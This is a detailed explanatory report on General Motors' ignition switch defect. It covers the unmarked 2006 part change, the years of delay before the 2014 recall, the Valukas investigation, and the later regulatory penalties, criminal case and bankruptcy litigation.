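About 95,000 faulty switches went to dealers and wholesalers, according to General Motors' press release *GM Moves to Secure Recalled Ignition Switches* (28 March 2014). Repair shops had put about 90,000 of them into older cars before the recall, so those cars still had the defect after the repair. That left about 5,000, and Barra said it wasn't practical to look for several thousand switches among 2.2 million vehicles and thousands of retailers.

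The switch was also sold inside larger assemblies. GM's recall bulletin for the later cars, *Ignition Switch Replacement* (2014), lists five ignition housing kits, each with its own part number, that "contain or may contain" the defective switch. A repair shop could therefore have installed a defective switch without ordering part 10392423.

### Which cars to recall

GM could be much more selective in replacing a neighboring part, the ignition cylinder, which is the lock that the key fits into. In 2014 it also recalled these cars because a fault in the cylinder sometimes let drivers remove the key when the ignition was not off. GM had redesigned the cylinder, and its records showed which cars had the new one, either from the factory or from a later repair. General Motors' *Replace Ignition Key* (2014) told dealers to leave the cylinders in those cars alone and supply new keys. All of those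 cars still needed a new switch.

GM could also be selective about replacing the switch itself in other models. Its sales records suggested that repair shops had put the defective switch into some cars it was never meant for. In August 2014 GM sent dealers a second bulletin called *Ignition Switch Replacement* (2014), with instructions to take off the steering column trim and read the number on the switch. Dealers replaced the switch if the number was 10392423 or 15886190, and otherwise put the trim back. GM allowed an hour for the inspection.

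That check worked because the correct switches for those models had different part numbers. The different numbers had not, however, stopped repair shops from fitting the wrong switch. In a 2008 Cobalt, a dealer could not have used the part number to tell a good switch from a bad one, because both had the same number.

GM therefore recalled all the later cars. On 28 March 2014 it notified NHTSA that defective spare switches might be in the 2008 to 2010 Cobalt, G5, Solstice and Sky and the 2008 to 2011 HHR. This added 823,788 cars to the recall, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the agency's case against GM for reporting the defect late. GM told owners that dealers would replace the switch whether or not it was the original.

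Very few of those cars could have had an old switch. Even if all 5,000 or so missing spares had ended up in them, only about one car in 165 would have had one. In the invented example, that share would raise the later cars' rate only from 1 to about 1.1, so stray spares probably did little to confuse GM's investigators. But they made the recall much larger. The March extension brought the US total to 2,190,934 cars, and GM included 38 percent of them only because it could not rule out an old switch.

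## How was the change found, and how much delay did it cause?

GM's engineers noticed the effect of the new switch years before they learned that it existed. One of them suspected a change and asked DeGiorgio in 2009, but DeGiorgio said there had been none. GM learned of the change in April 2013, from a lawsuit over the death of Brooke Melton, and took another nine months to decide on a recall.

### A pattern that stopped after 2007

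In the spring of 2007, NHTSA officials told GM staff that they were worried about the number of Cobalts and Ions whose airbags had not inflated in crashes. They also asked about a July 2005 crash in Maryland that killed a 16-year-old driver. In response, GM had John Sprague, an engineer who worked mainly with its lawyers, keep a list of such crashes. In May, its product investigations group raised the subject at the first meeting in the recall process, then did nothing more about it. Valukas told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in June 2014 that Sprague gathered information for years and that GM did nothing else about the problem until 2009.

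People outside GM had already worked out the cause, which did not require knowing that GM had changed the switch. Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, investigated the October 2006 crash that killed Amy Rademaker and Natasha Weigel. He found the switch in the Accessory position, and he located a GM service bulletin and five complaints to NHTSA about stalling Cobalts. In February 2007 he concluded that the key's position had kept the airbags from inflating. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion in April.

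GM had an electronic copy of Young's report in 2007, but no engineer who investigated the switches remembered seeing it before 2014, according to MPR News. At the June hearing, Representative Morgan Griffith said that only one person, a legal assistant, had opened the file in about six years.

Sprague came to suspect the ignition too. He saw that the airbag failures stopped after model year 2007 and wondered whether GM had changed the switch. In May 2009 the supplier of the Cobalt's airbag module reported on a 2008 crash that killed two people. The module had recorded the key in Off at one point, and the supplier gave this as one of two possible reasons the airbags failed. Sprague then went to see DeGiorgio and asked whether the switch had changed, and DeGiorgio said it had not.

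### Fish scales

GM did not assign anyone to investigate until the summer of 2011, when its lawyers pressed for it. The lawyers had noticed that in several injury and death claims the car's recorder showed the key in Accessory or Off. They called this an "anomaly" because nobody had yet traced it to the switch's low torque. A GM engineer told them that the anomaly had disabled the airbags in a Tennessee crash that killed a 25-year-old nursing student around the end of 2009. GM, facing possible punitive damages, settled that case three months later.

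The lawyers met the product investigations group on 27 July 2011. Sprague showed photographs of three of the worst crashes and pointed out the positions of the ignition keys. The group gave the case to Brian Stouffer, whose inquiry lasted about two and a half years (Insurance Journal, 2014). In August, Sprague told Stouffer that the failures seemed to be limited to model years 2005 to 2007.

By March 2012 Stouffer had made little progress. He thought the fault might be electrical, with a "bounce" in the switch's signal making it look as if the key had moved. Late that month Sprague and several electrical engineers went to a salvage yard to test the idea. One of them noticed that the key of a 2006 Cobalt turned very easily. They sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for scales made for weighing fish, and used them to measure the force needed to turn the keys in that car and other Cobalts.

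One of the electrical engineers wrote down the readings, then searched GM's records and found the customer complaints and the 2005 service bulletin. The next day he told his boss that the key was probably slipping out of Run and that this was why the airbags failed. His boss told the senior manager of the investigations group and GM's in-house safety lawyer the same day. By about the end of March 2012, GM had a well-supported explanation based on a few simple measurements and its own files, but it still did not know about the 2006 change.

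The investigations group was slow to accept the electrical engineer's explanation. In April the senior manager, who had kept the word "stall" out of the 2005 bulletin, told colleagues that he had "not heard of" any complaints about low torque since that year. Stouffer kept asking the electrical engineers to look for other causes. The safety lawyer then asked a GM vice president to take charge and move the case along. On 15 May the vice president heard the explanation and encouraged the group to confirm it more scientifically. A week later the engineers did so with the survey of 44 cars.

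That survey also showed that the switches in the later cars were stronger. In early 2012, Stouffer asked DeGiorgio about any changes that might explain the difference, and DeGiorgio said there were no relevant ones. In its admissions to the U.S. Department of Justice, GM described Stouffer and others as baffled by this. They could have opened a switch from an earlier car and one from a later car to compare them, but they did not go on to do so.

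Over the following months Stouffer, his managers and the lawyers met infrequently. An executive who oversaw some of these meetings later said the group was by then choosing a remedy and deciding which cars to recall, and was no longer looking for the cause. Some members wanted an affordable repair that customers would like, and enough parts to carry it out. They also wanted a "complete root cause" to give NHTSA and the public, which meant explaining why the later cars were unaffected. In late July 2012 a newly hired GM lawyer asked colleagues why the company had not recalled the Cobalt. They answered that the engineers had not yet found a solution.

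### The Melton lawsuit

Brooke Melton was a 29-year-old nurse, according to the public radio station WBOI (2014). Her parents' lawyer had found the 2005 service bulletin, and he argued that a stall had made her lose control. The lawsuit was not about airbags. He asked GM for its documents on the switch and any changes to the design. GM replied that it had made no changes that would affect the torque needed to turn the key out of Run.

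Mark Hood, an engineer working for the Melton family, compared the switch from Melton's 2005 Cobalt with one from a later model and found that they differed inside. On 29 April 2013 the family's lawyer questioned DeGiorgio under oath and showed him X-ray images of the two switches. The detent plunger in Melton's switch was much shorter. DeGiorgio admitted that he could see the difference, according to Aubernon's *DeGiorgio* (2014), but denied knowing of any change that would explain it.

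The next day DeGiorgio took apart a switch from a 2005 Cobalt and one from a later car and saw that their plungers were different lengths. He has acknowledged that he knew then that the design had changed and that he must have been the engineer responsible. He says he told his boss and another supervisor, and that they advised him to let the legal department handle it.

The Meltons' engineer took a day to settle a question that GM's investigators had been asking since 2009. Valukas testified that they had put it to DeGiorgio four times, and that his answers were one of the reasons the recall took a decade. But the investigators relied on those answers although they could have checked them. Representative Tim Murphy, who chaired the June hearing, pointed out that in more than seven years of inquiries GM had never done what the engineer did.

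GM's safety lawyer hired an outside expert in early May to examine the switches, and Stouffer understood that he was to pause his own work. By July the expert had confirmed that the later Cobalts had longer plungers and springs. Stouffer and his manager did not hear the results until after GM settled the Melton case. This may be why Valukas told Congress that confirmation took until almost October. Valukas said he had no good answer when asked why it took so long.

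On 22 June 2013, while GM waited for the expert, a 23-year-old man died near Roxton Pond, Quebec, when his 2007 Cobalt left the highway and hit trees. The driver's airbag did not inflate, and the recorder showed the key in the Accessory position. The crash happened almost eight weeks after DeGiorgio had opened the two switches.

In July GM's outside lawyers advised the company to settle with the Meltons. They warned that the family's lawyer could argue convincingly that GM had known of the defect since the first Cobalts and "essentially has done nothing to correct the problem for the last nine years". At the end of August GM agreed to pay $5 million.

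At the June 2014 hearing, Representative Phil Gingrey asked whether anyone would know about the defect if the Meltons had not sued. Valukas said yes, because GM had an open investigation and growing evidence against the switch. He is probably right that the defect would have come out eventually. But after GM identified the switch, the investigation had already gone almost a year without a recall, and the Meltons' side supplied the explanation GM had been waiting for.

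### From confirmation to recall

In late October 2013 Delphi sent GM documents confirming the 2006 change and the unchanged part number. GM put the case into its formal recall process only after receiving them, and the first meeting was on 5 November. By then GM's investigation had lasted about 804 days.

On 7 November GM staff gave NHTSA a presentation about how quickly the company dealt with safety defects, but did not mention the ignition switch. According to one slide, GM took an average of 13 days in 2012 to decide on a recall after a problem entered the recall process. GM took 87 days to make that decision for the ignition switch.

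The decision belonged to a committee of three vice presidents, which normally met every week. GM's staff planned to present the case on 18 November, then postponed it to 3 December because it was complex, and then to 17 December. Just before the 17 December meeting, the director in charge of the process told one of the vice presidents that GM should not "rush a decision" when it might be unable to repair customers' cars for some time. The committee asked for more study. Mary Barra later told Congress that the committee had not received all the information, and MPR News reported that it did not immediately learn of the deaths.

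GM has admitted that everyone involved understood by then that a Cobalt recall was inevitable. According to The Truth About Cars' *GM Parts Order Center Of New Evidence Surrounding Ignition Recall* (2014), GM ordered 500,000 replacement switches in mid-December, a day after senior executives discussed the Cobalt, and asked for fast delivery. Insurance Journal (2014) noted that GM did not tell NHTSA about the order in December and that Valukas did not mention it in his report. GM answered that it had given NHTSA a complete timeline of the recall and did not have to disclose a parts order.

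The order makes it hard to believe that GM was still unsure whether the old switches needed replacing. It does not prove that the committee had already decided, since a company can buy parts in case it needs them.

It was reasonable for GM to want the parts ready before a recall, but it could have warned owners without them. In mid-June 2014, four months after the recall began, dealers had repaired only about 177,000 cars, and some owners complained that they could not get the part. GM told owners waiting for a repair to drive with nothing on the ring but the key, and said that its own tests and NHTSA's review had found this safe. It could have given owners the same advice in 2012 and told them that the airbags might fail.

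The committee voted for the first recall on 31 January 2014, and GM announced it a week later. GM left out the Ion, although its engineers had found low torque in that car in the 2012 survey. Some GM employees later said they had thought the Ion's electronics and the position of its switch made it less vulnerable. Others said Stouffer had made a mistake in collecting reports about the Ion, so it seemed not to have the problem. The Ion's crash records were also less useful than the Cobalt's, because its airbag module could not record the key's position after losing power. The press criticized GM for recalling so few models, and on 24 February the committee voted to add the Ion and the others.

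### How much of the delay came from the part number?

In his report to GM's board, Valukas concluded that GM would very probably have recalled the cars sooner if its investigators had known about the change. Amend likewise wrote that a new part number would probably have led the investigators to connect the switch with the airbag failures, and might have saved lives. However, GM made that connection in the spring of 2012 without knowing about the change, and by its own admission still reported the defect about 20 months later than the law required.

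Keeping the old part number probably made little difference before 2009. GM was counting crashes rather than looking for their cause, and the first 2008 cars had not been on the road long enough to differ much from earlier models in the crash data. Young and the Indiana researchers had also shown that the cause could be found from a single wreck and a service bulletin.

The unchanged part number mattered most between 2009 and March 2012. Sprague had the right theory and had asked the right person. If the redesigned switch had been given a new number, he could have checked DeGiorgio's answer against a parts list and then found the longer plunger in the drawings. That would have explained the pattern in the crash reports. This period lasted 27 to 34 months, depending on when in 2009 he asked.

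The unchanged part number caused only part of that delay. GM took until July 2011 to appoint an investigator, and he achieved little in his first six months. Sprague would also have learned as much from an honest answer by DeGiorgio as from a new part number, so there is no way to divide the blame between the number and the denials.

GM had other records of the change. At the June hearing, Representative Jan Schakowsky read out an entry dated 1 June 2006 from GM's quality tracking system, which mentioned a new circuit board and "spring plunger implementation for performance improvement". She also quoted an email that five GM employees received the next day, about increasing the torque "to be within specifications". Valukas replied that the recipients worked mostly on warranty matters and that the message had meant nothing to them. These records weaken the claim that the change was impossible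 to find. But someone had to suspect the switch before searching for them, and the unchanged part number and DeGiorgio's denial gave investigators a reason not to suspect it.

Between April 2012 and April 2013, GM knew that the switch was the likely cause but could not explain why the later cars were better. The unchanged part number accounts for some of this delay, because GM wanted that explanation before it went to NHTSA. This was not a good reason to wait, because the engineers knew that cars built before some point in 2006 had weak switches, and GM could have recalled every car through model year 2007. It did this with the Cobalt in February 2014, without having confirmed when the new switch reached the assembly line.

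In its November 2013 presentation, GM said that in 2012 it had taken an average of 84 days from identifying a problem to carrying out the recall. At that average pace, counting from the survey of 22 May 2012, the recall would have come by mid-August. GM announced it 626 days after the survey, about 18 months later than that.

The old part number explains very little of the delay after 30 April 2013. By then GM had the two switches and DeGiorgio's own comparison of them. If the change had been properly recorded, GM would at most have avoided waiting for the outside expert and for Delphi's documents, which it had by the end of October.

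| Period | Length | What GM did not know | Delay due to the old number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to March 2012 | 27 to 34 months | That the switch was disabling the airbags | Probably much of it, together with the denials |
| April 2012 to April 2013 | 13 months | Why later cars were unaffected | Some |
| May 2013 to January 2014 | 9 months | Nothing essential | Little or none |

Whether a new part number would have saved lives depends on how quickly GM would have used the information. Suppose Sprague had learned of the change in June 2009, the earliest likely date. GM took 22 months to go from the fish scales to the recall decision. At that pace, it would have recalled the cars in about April 2011, too late for the student in Tennessee and for Brooke Melton, but two years before the crash in Quebec. At its 2012 average of 84 days, it would have acted by September 2009, before all three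 crashes. Even then, owners would have had to bring their cars in for the repair.

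## Who was held responsible, and was it a cover-up?

GM has admitted that from the spring of 2012 it failed to disclose a defect it knew to be deadly, and it paid the US government about $935 million over that failure. Nobody has established why Raymond DeGiorgio kept the old part number in April 2006. People who argue about a "cover-up" often conflate the failure to disclose with the unchanged part number, although the two involved different people who knew different things.

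### DeGiorgio's decision

Valukas blamed the unmarked change on one engineer, DeGiorgio. Valukas's report, as quoted by Fortune, called keeping the same part number DeGiorgio's "deliberate decision". Valukas later told the Senate that DeGiorgio had concealed the change by keeping the number.

Neither statement settles the motive. An engineer can deliberately keep a part number just to save paperwork, even though doing so hides the change. To show that DeGiorgio meant to hide a defect, an investigator would need evidence that he thought the old switch was a problem worth hiding and kept the number for that reason. Valukas could show that DeGiorgio chose to keep the number, but not why. He wrote that DeGiorgio "offers no explanation", in a passage quoted by Automotive News Europe.

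DeGiorgio's account shifted once the evidence was public. Until 2013, he had denied any change to the switch. On 19 May 2014, during almost ten hours of questioning, he said he had forgotten authorizing the change because it was one of several made years earlier, according to the International Business Times. He told Valukas's team that, looking back, he should have changed the part number, and conceded that a change in fit, form and function like this one required a new number. By November he was telling the press "I did what I was supposed to do", which Aubernon used as a headline.

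He could plausibly have forgotten the change, which was one item in a bundle that also included a new circuit board, and GM's investigators first asked him about it three years later. Forgetting is less plausible because he had called this part "the switch from hell" and colleagues kept complaining about it. He also had a possible motive for hiding the change, since he had knowingly approved a switch below specification and a new part number might have prompted someone to ask what was wrong with the old switch. But nobody has produced evidence that he reasoned this way, and Fortune, which was hard on him, found no sign that he had been preparing an alibi.

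His denials are stronger evidence against him than the part number is. In 2012 he gave a safety investigator a false answer to a direct question, but that is weak evidence of what he intended in 2006.

### Documented but not marked

GM's internal records are the best evidence against a plot in 2006. An engineer trying to hide the longer plunger from everyone would probably not have let it appear in a tracking system and in an email to five colleagues. A conspiracy would also have required those colleagues to understand that the old switch was dangerous and agree to keep quiet, and there is no evidence of either. Still, the records do not excuse leaving the part number unchanged, because neither dealers nor NHTSA could read them.

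GM's account of the records also changed. In June 2014 Mary Barra told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the design change "was not documented" and that the person responsible had left the company. Fifteen months later GM admitted the opposite to the U.S. Department of Justice. The later account is more reliable because GM risked prosecution if it gave false information or contradicted the agreed facts. It also spreads the blame more widely than Barra did.

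At the same hearing, Representative Joe Barton read from emails between DeGiorgio and Delphi's engineers about upcoming changes to the switch. The subject line mentioned "tooling tweaks" and "process capability" but not torque. Barton asked whether they had chosen those words to hide a safety problem. Valukas said GM's side had not, but he could not speak for Delphi. Delphi had refused to take part in his investigation, as Amend reported, so he had interviewed none of its staff and seen only some of its documents. His finding about the 2006 change therefore rests mostly on evidence from GM.

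### What Valukas meant by a cover-up

Representative Tim Murphy asked Valukas to define "cover-up." Valukas said he had looked for people who knew they had a safety issue and took steps to conceal it, and had found none. By this definition, almost nothing GM did in 2006 could be a cover-up, because its engineers treated the stalls as an inconvenience rather than a safety issue until about 2009.

He blamed incompetence and neglect instead. Witnesses had told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody intends to carry out, and the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point at others.

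Murphy then asked whether it would be a cover-up if people moved slowly on a safety issue. Valukas said it could be, if they did so deliberately. He thought an investigator who had no deadline and let a case wait its turn was guilty of something other than a cover-up.

That answer is hard to reconcile with GM's 2015 admission that staff who knew of the danger had delayed the recall until they could "fully package, present, explain, and handle" the problem, and had taken active steps to keep the problem out of the normal recall process. Their wish to prepare first explains the delay, but it also confirms that the delay was deliberate.

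In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx said that GM had "actively concealed the truth from NHTSA and the public". For that to be true, GM must have known of the danger, kept it from the regulator and done more than stay silent. GM's admissions cover all three for the period from 2012 to 2014, but there is no comparable evidence for 2006. In October 2012, for example, five months after the salvage-yard survey had confirmed the low torque, GM staff assured NHTSA that the company handled safety problems methodically and efficiently, while they were keeping the switch defect outside the process they described.

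NHTSA had missed the defect too. It reviewed data on the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and 2010, and both times found too little to justify a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2014). In a later review of its own conduct, NHTSA repeated that GM had hidden information. But it also admitted that it had misunderstood how the airbags worked and had discounted theories that proved correct, including the Wisconsin trooper's, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case*.

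### An investigator from GM's own law firm

Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, was chairman of Jenner & Block, which Insurance Journal described as GM's outside counsel. He had found no conspiracy at GM before he and two colleagues signed the settlement of the criminal case as GM's attorneys in September 2015.

This is a serious conflict of interest, but it does not make his findings wrong. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected 41 million documents. Prosecutors, who had reason to check the results, called the investigation "swift and robust" and credited GM for sharing the findings.

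The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the report an "elaborate whitewash" and the 2006 switch a "silent remedy" in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014). "Silent remedy" is accurate if it means that GM put a better part in new cars and told nobody, but the evidence from 2006 does not show that GM knew it was fixing a safety defect.

The group's best objection was to Valukas's conclusion that GM's engineers did not regard a stall as a safety problem. In a letter to him on 17 June, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) pointed out that GM had lost a federal case in the 1970s over whether stalling was a safety problem. In May 2004 a GM committee had also recalled some Oldsmobile Bravadas and GMC Envoys because they could stall. NHTSA had asked 76 owners of the cars under investigation whether stalling was a safety hazard, and all said yes. According to the letter,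 the GM official who reported that recall also headed product investigations, the team that looked into the Cobalt a year later and decided that its stalls did not call for a recall.

GM's admissions to the Justice Department strengthen the objection. In March 2010, nine days before Brooke Melton died, GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect in itself. The weak switch also cut the power steering.

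Before it changed the switch, GM as a company therefore had good reason to know that a stall could be dangerous. That makes its failure to recall the cars in 2005 harder to excuse. It is weaker evidence of fault by DeGiorgio, whose job was to design switches, not to decide on recalls.

The group's criticism of Valukas for setting aside 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to NHTSA for the recalled models is weaker. That total covers claims regardless of cause, and NHTSA's reporting system had no code for ignition switches. GM had listed the component in Melton's death as "Unknown". The group made a stronger point when it complained that Valukas had not examined why GM chose the short plunger in 2001, when a design with a longer one already existed.

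The letter called the report "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and concluded that its purpose was to avoid prosecution. If so, it only partly succeeded. Prosecutors charged GM but agreed to defer the case, partly because GM had cooperated. The report also had gaps. Insurance Journal reported that when the emails about the December 2013 parts order came to light, Valukas told the press that they did not change his conclusions.

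### What GM's lawyers knew

Murphy was more concerned about the lawyers than the engineers. He wanted to know whether the lawyers had consciously withheld information from people suing GM, which he said would be the crux of a cover-up. GM had told the Meltons that it had made no change affecting the switch's torque, and DeGiorgio was telling GM's engineers the same thing. The statement was false, but showing that the lawyers were hiding the truth would require proof that they knew it was false when they made it.

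Valukas told the committee that he had written to the victims' main lawyers but none had replied. He had also interviewed GM's outside lawyers, and his firm had read the legal department's emails about these cases. He found no evidence that GM had settled a case to prevent a recall. Murphy replied that getting no response was not the same as having the facts.

Senator Claire McCaskill made a broader charge that is easier to support. She told the Senate Commerce Committee that GM's habit of "lawyering up" and minimizing its liability one lawsuit at a time had killed its customers. Her charge requires only that lawyers settled claims while the cars stayed on the road, not that they had a secret plan. GM's lawyers did this after the Tennessee crash and again with the Meltons. GM has admitted that its in-house safety lawyer and others knew about the airbags from the spring of 2012. But the same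 lawyer had asked a vice president to speed up the investigation, which someone trying to bury it would be unlikely to do.

McCaskill also demanded to know how GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, had kept his job. According to Valukas, Millikin had not known about the problem.

### Fifteen dismissals

GM parted with 15 employees and disciplined five others, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. Barra said some had failed to act and others had acted too slowly. GM gave the House committee their names in confidence. DeGiorgio lost his job in early June 2014 after a two-month suspension on full pay.

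Representatives Diana DeGette and Jan Schakowsky complained that top executives had not been held responsible. Barra had been in charge of product development since 2011, and an executive brought in to work on the airbag problem in 2012 had reported to her for part of that time. She testified that he never mentioned it and that she first heard of the ignition switch defect on 31 January 2014. Valukas found that senior leaders had not known about the defect. DeGette replied that their ignorance was itself alarming and did not absolve them.

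### The consent order of May 2014

GM settled with NHTSA on 16 May 2014, before Valukas had finished his report. In the consent order, a settlement that the government can enforce in court, GM admitted that it had failed to report the defect within the required five working days and agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum. GM also owed NHTSA $7,000 a day, from 4 April until it delivered the Valukas report, for answering the agency's questions late. This would have added $616,000 if GM had taken until the 30 June deadline.

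The law allowed a penalty of up to $7,000 for each car but capped the total for a related series of violations at $35 million. GM paid that maximum, which came to about $16 for each of the 2,190,934 recalled cars. Without the cap, the penalty could have reached $15.3 billion. Schakowsky called the $35 million "a slap on the wrist" for a company with more than $150 billion in revenue, and Foxx asked Congress to raise the maximum to $300 million.

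The oversight terms were more demanding. For a year, GM had to meet with NHTSA every month and give it a list of every safety issue under investigation in cars already on the road. The order ran for three years, but some duties had no end date. GM can no longer postpone a recall decision on the grounds that it has not found the precise cause of a defect or does not yet have a repair, which were its main reasons for waiting in 2012 and 2013. It must also protect employees who report safety concerns.

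GM promised to train its staff to document their work properly, but none of the terms dealt with part numbers. The order left the government free to bring criminal charges.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors in New York charged GM in September 2015 and suspended the case the same day under a deferred prosecution agreement, which meant they would drop the charges if GM met certain conditions for three years. GM admitted to a detailed statement of facts, forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor.

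The first charge was a scheme to conceal material facts from NHTSA. The second was wire fraud, meaning fraud by electronic communication, and concerned used-car buyers. After GM staff learned that the switch could disable the airbags, dealers sold about 800 used cars with the weak switch under GM's certification program. GM's online advertising assured buyers that dealers had checked the ignition systems and keys.

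Both charges cover the spring of 2012 to February 2014. Prosecutors described the 2006 change and the unchanged part number as background but did not charge GM for either. They dated GM's knowledge of the safety defect to 2012. Today's GM is also legally separate from the company that made the change, having bought its business out of bankruptcy in 2009. In the agreement, the new GM admitted facts about the old company without accepting responsibility for them.

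The monitor was to review how GM corrected earlier safety statements, how it passed information from lawsuits to the people who decided on recalls, whether it followed its own recall process, and how it handled known defects in certified used cars. The government approved Bart Schwartz, a former prosecutor who ran a compliance firm, for the job in October 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors Company*. He had no power to second-guess GM's engineering or its recall decisions, and tracking changes to parts was not among his tasks.

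No current or former executive would face charges, according to MPR News' *General Motors to settle criminal case over ignition switches* (2015). The agreement did not protect individuals from prosecution, but Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a defect, so prosecutors had to rely on other laws. Charging an individual was probably also harder because the duty to report belonged to GM rather than to any employee, and because nobody at GM could report a defect until the recall committee had voted.

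The case ended without a conviction. Prosecutors told the court in September 2018 that GM had kept to the agreement, and Judge Alison Nathan dismissed the charges on 19 September (Shepardson, 2018, *U.S. judge dismisses GM ignition switch criminal case*).

### The bankruptcy sale and the owners

The old General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009. On 5 July a judge approved the sale of most of its business to a new company financed by the US Treasury, and the sale closed five days later. The new GM took the business "free and clear" of most of the old company's liabilities. It accepted claims over crashes after the sale, but people hurt in earlier crashes could claim only against what was left of the old company. When owners began suing over the switch in 2014, GM asked the bankruptcy court to enforce those terms. Kenneth Feinberg's compensation fund covered crashes both before and after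 the sale, but it paid only for deaths and injuries, not for cars' lost value.

A company in bankruptcy must give people with claims against it a chance to object. It must write to those it knows about or could reasonably identify, but it can notify the rest through a newspaper. The old GM had not written to owners about the switch. In April 2015 Judge Robert Gerber ruled that it should have, but that the sale still barred most of their claims because their objections would not have changed its terms.

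In July 2016 the federal appeals court in New York overturned most of that decision (*In re Motors Liquidation Company*). The judges noted that carmakers must keep records of their cars' first owners, so the old GM could have found many of these people. They also disagreed that an objection would have been pointless. The government had wanted a quick sale and had negotiated with other groups, so the owners might have won concessions too. The court ruled that enforcing the sale terms against people who never had a chance to object would violate their right to due process, so they could pursue the new GM. The Supreme Court declined to hear GM's appeal in 2017.

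The owners still had to prove their claims, but they could get into court without showing a cover-up. It was enough that the old GM knew, or reasonably should have known, about the defect and had not told them.

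## What would have obliged GM to disclose the change?

In 2006 no US rule required a carmaker to tell NHTSA that it had changed a part, even if the change corrected a known fault. GM had to report safety defects, submit data on injuries and complaints, and give the agency copies of the bulletins it sent to dealers. But GM had decided that the stalls were an inconvenience rather than a safety defect, and it told dealers nothing about the new switch, so on its own view of the facts it had nothing to report.

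### Five working days from a decision

*Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days of determining that the defect is related to safety. NHTSA's head can also make that determination. The five-day limit was already in force when Carter replied for NHTSA, in *FMVSR Interpretation* (1971), to a truck maker that wanted 15 days.

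The five days begin only when someone decides that the defect affects safety. The statute defines safety broadly enough to include an unreasonable risk of accidents, so a stall could qualify even if the airbags worked. In the summer of 2005, GM's staff decided that the stalls were not a safety issue. After that, GM could treat a stronger switch as an ordinary improvement to new cars.

GM's internal procedure could further delay the start of the reporting period, because only its recall committee could decide on a recall. GM reported the defect five working days after the committee voted, which was on time if the period began with the vote. The report was about 20 months late counting from the spring of 2012, when GM's staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags. GM accepted the earlier starting point when it settled with the government.

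The law is stricter than GM's procedure suggests. In an earlier case against GM, a federal court held in 1983 that a manufacturer's duty to report also arises when it should have determined that a defect affects safety. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting by never making a decision. But NHTSA can use that argument only if it learns of the defect without the company's report.

A recall report would probably have revealed the 2006 change, because a manufacturer's first report must explain how the recalled cars differ from similar cars it left out. So GM's engineers had some reason to want an explanation for the later cars before going to NHTSA. But the regulation also provides for corrections, which a manufacturer must send within five working days of getting new information. GM could have reported what it knew in 2012 and added the longer plunger when it learned of it.

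Breaking the five-day rule carried no criminal penalty of its own, but Congress set one for deliberately misleading NHTSA in certain other reports, including early warning data, about defects that had killed or seriously injured someone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), people escape this penalty if they did not know that the violation would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury and they correct the report within a reasonable time, generally 30 days.

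When the U.S. Department of Justice charged GM with fraud, it argued that the company's press statements had given it a second reason to disclose the defect. It reasoned that because GM had said in June 2005 that the stalls were not a safety concern, GM had to correct that statement once it knew they were. This argument is much weaker for April 2006, when GM's engineers still seem to have believed the statement.

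### What GM had to send NHTSA anyway

Until 2000, NHTSA relied mainly on drivers' complaints and manufacturers' bulletins to find defects. Congress then ordered it to collect more data, and NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting, Foreign Defect Reporting, and Motor Vehicle and Equipment Recall* (2013) describes the resulting system. Every quarter, larger carmakers report their production figures and any claims or notices of deaths and injuries. They also report how many complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and field reports they received. A field report is an account by a company employee or representative of a failure, and carmakers must send NHTSA copies of many of these reports. They sort the figures into 20 categories, such as steering, airbags and the electrical system.

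A harm or a complaint triggers these reports even if the manufacturer has not decided that a part is defective. But the manufacturer does not have to report design changes. A successful fix shows up in the reports only as fewer complaints about later cars, the same pattern that had puzzled GM's engineers.

From 2003 to 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports on the cars it later recalled. It also sent about 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries, about 90 of which involved at least one death. These figures come from a 2015 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*.

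Some field reports described the fault clearly. In March 2005 a GM employee wrote that a Cobalt had stalled on a highway when the employee's knee hit a leather key holder. GM filed that report under "Engine and Engine Cooling" and a similar 2007 report about a Pontiac Solstice under "Electrical". For the 2006 Wisconsin crash, GM used none of the categories, although the state trooper's report named both the ignition switch and the airbags.

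GM also had to send NHTSA copies of its bulletins about defects, whether or not it thought the defects affected safety. Copies are due within five working days of the end of the month in which the manufacturer issues the bulletin, according to FindLaw's *Notices, bulletins, customer satisfaction campaigns, consumer advisories, and other communications*. A version of the ignition bulletin entered NHTSA's database in February 2007. It avoided the word "stall", and GM had filed it under "Steering", perhaps because it said the key was more likely to slip while the car was turning.

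The rule on bulletins came closest to covering the new switch, because it extends to notices about product improvements. GM would have had to send NHTSA a copy of any notice to its dealers about the switch, but it didn't tell them about it. In 2016 NHTSA pointed out that the duty also covers parts suppliers that write to carmakers. That would probably not have helped here, since the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, concerns communications to more than one recipient, and Delphi's known messages about the change went only to GM.

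### Why NHTSA missed the pattern

In September 2007 a NHTSA employee proposed an investigation of airbag failures in early Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel turned the proposal down in November and did not record why. According to NHTSA staff, the panel thought the airbags had not inflated because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. NHTSA's airbag investigator also argued that comparable cars had a similar complaint rate.

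NHTSA's head of enforcement wanted more information quickly because people had died. The panel asked for someone to monitor the problem, but the employee assigned to do so left in 2008 and nobody took over.

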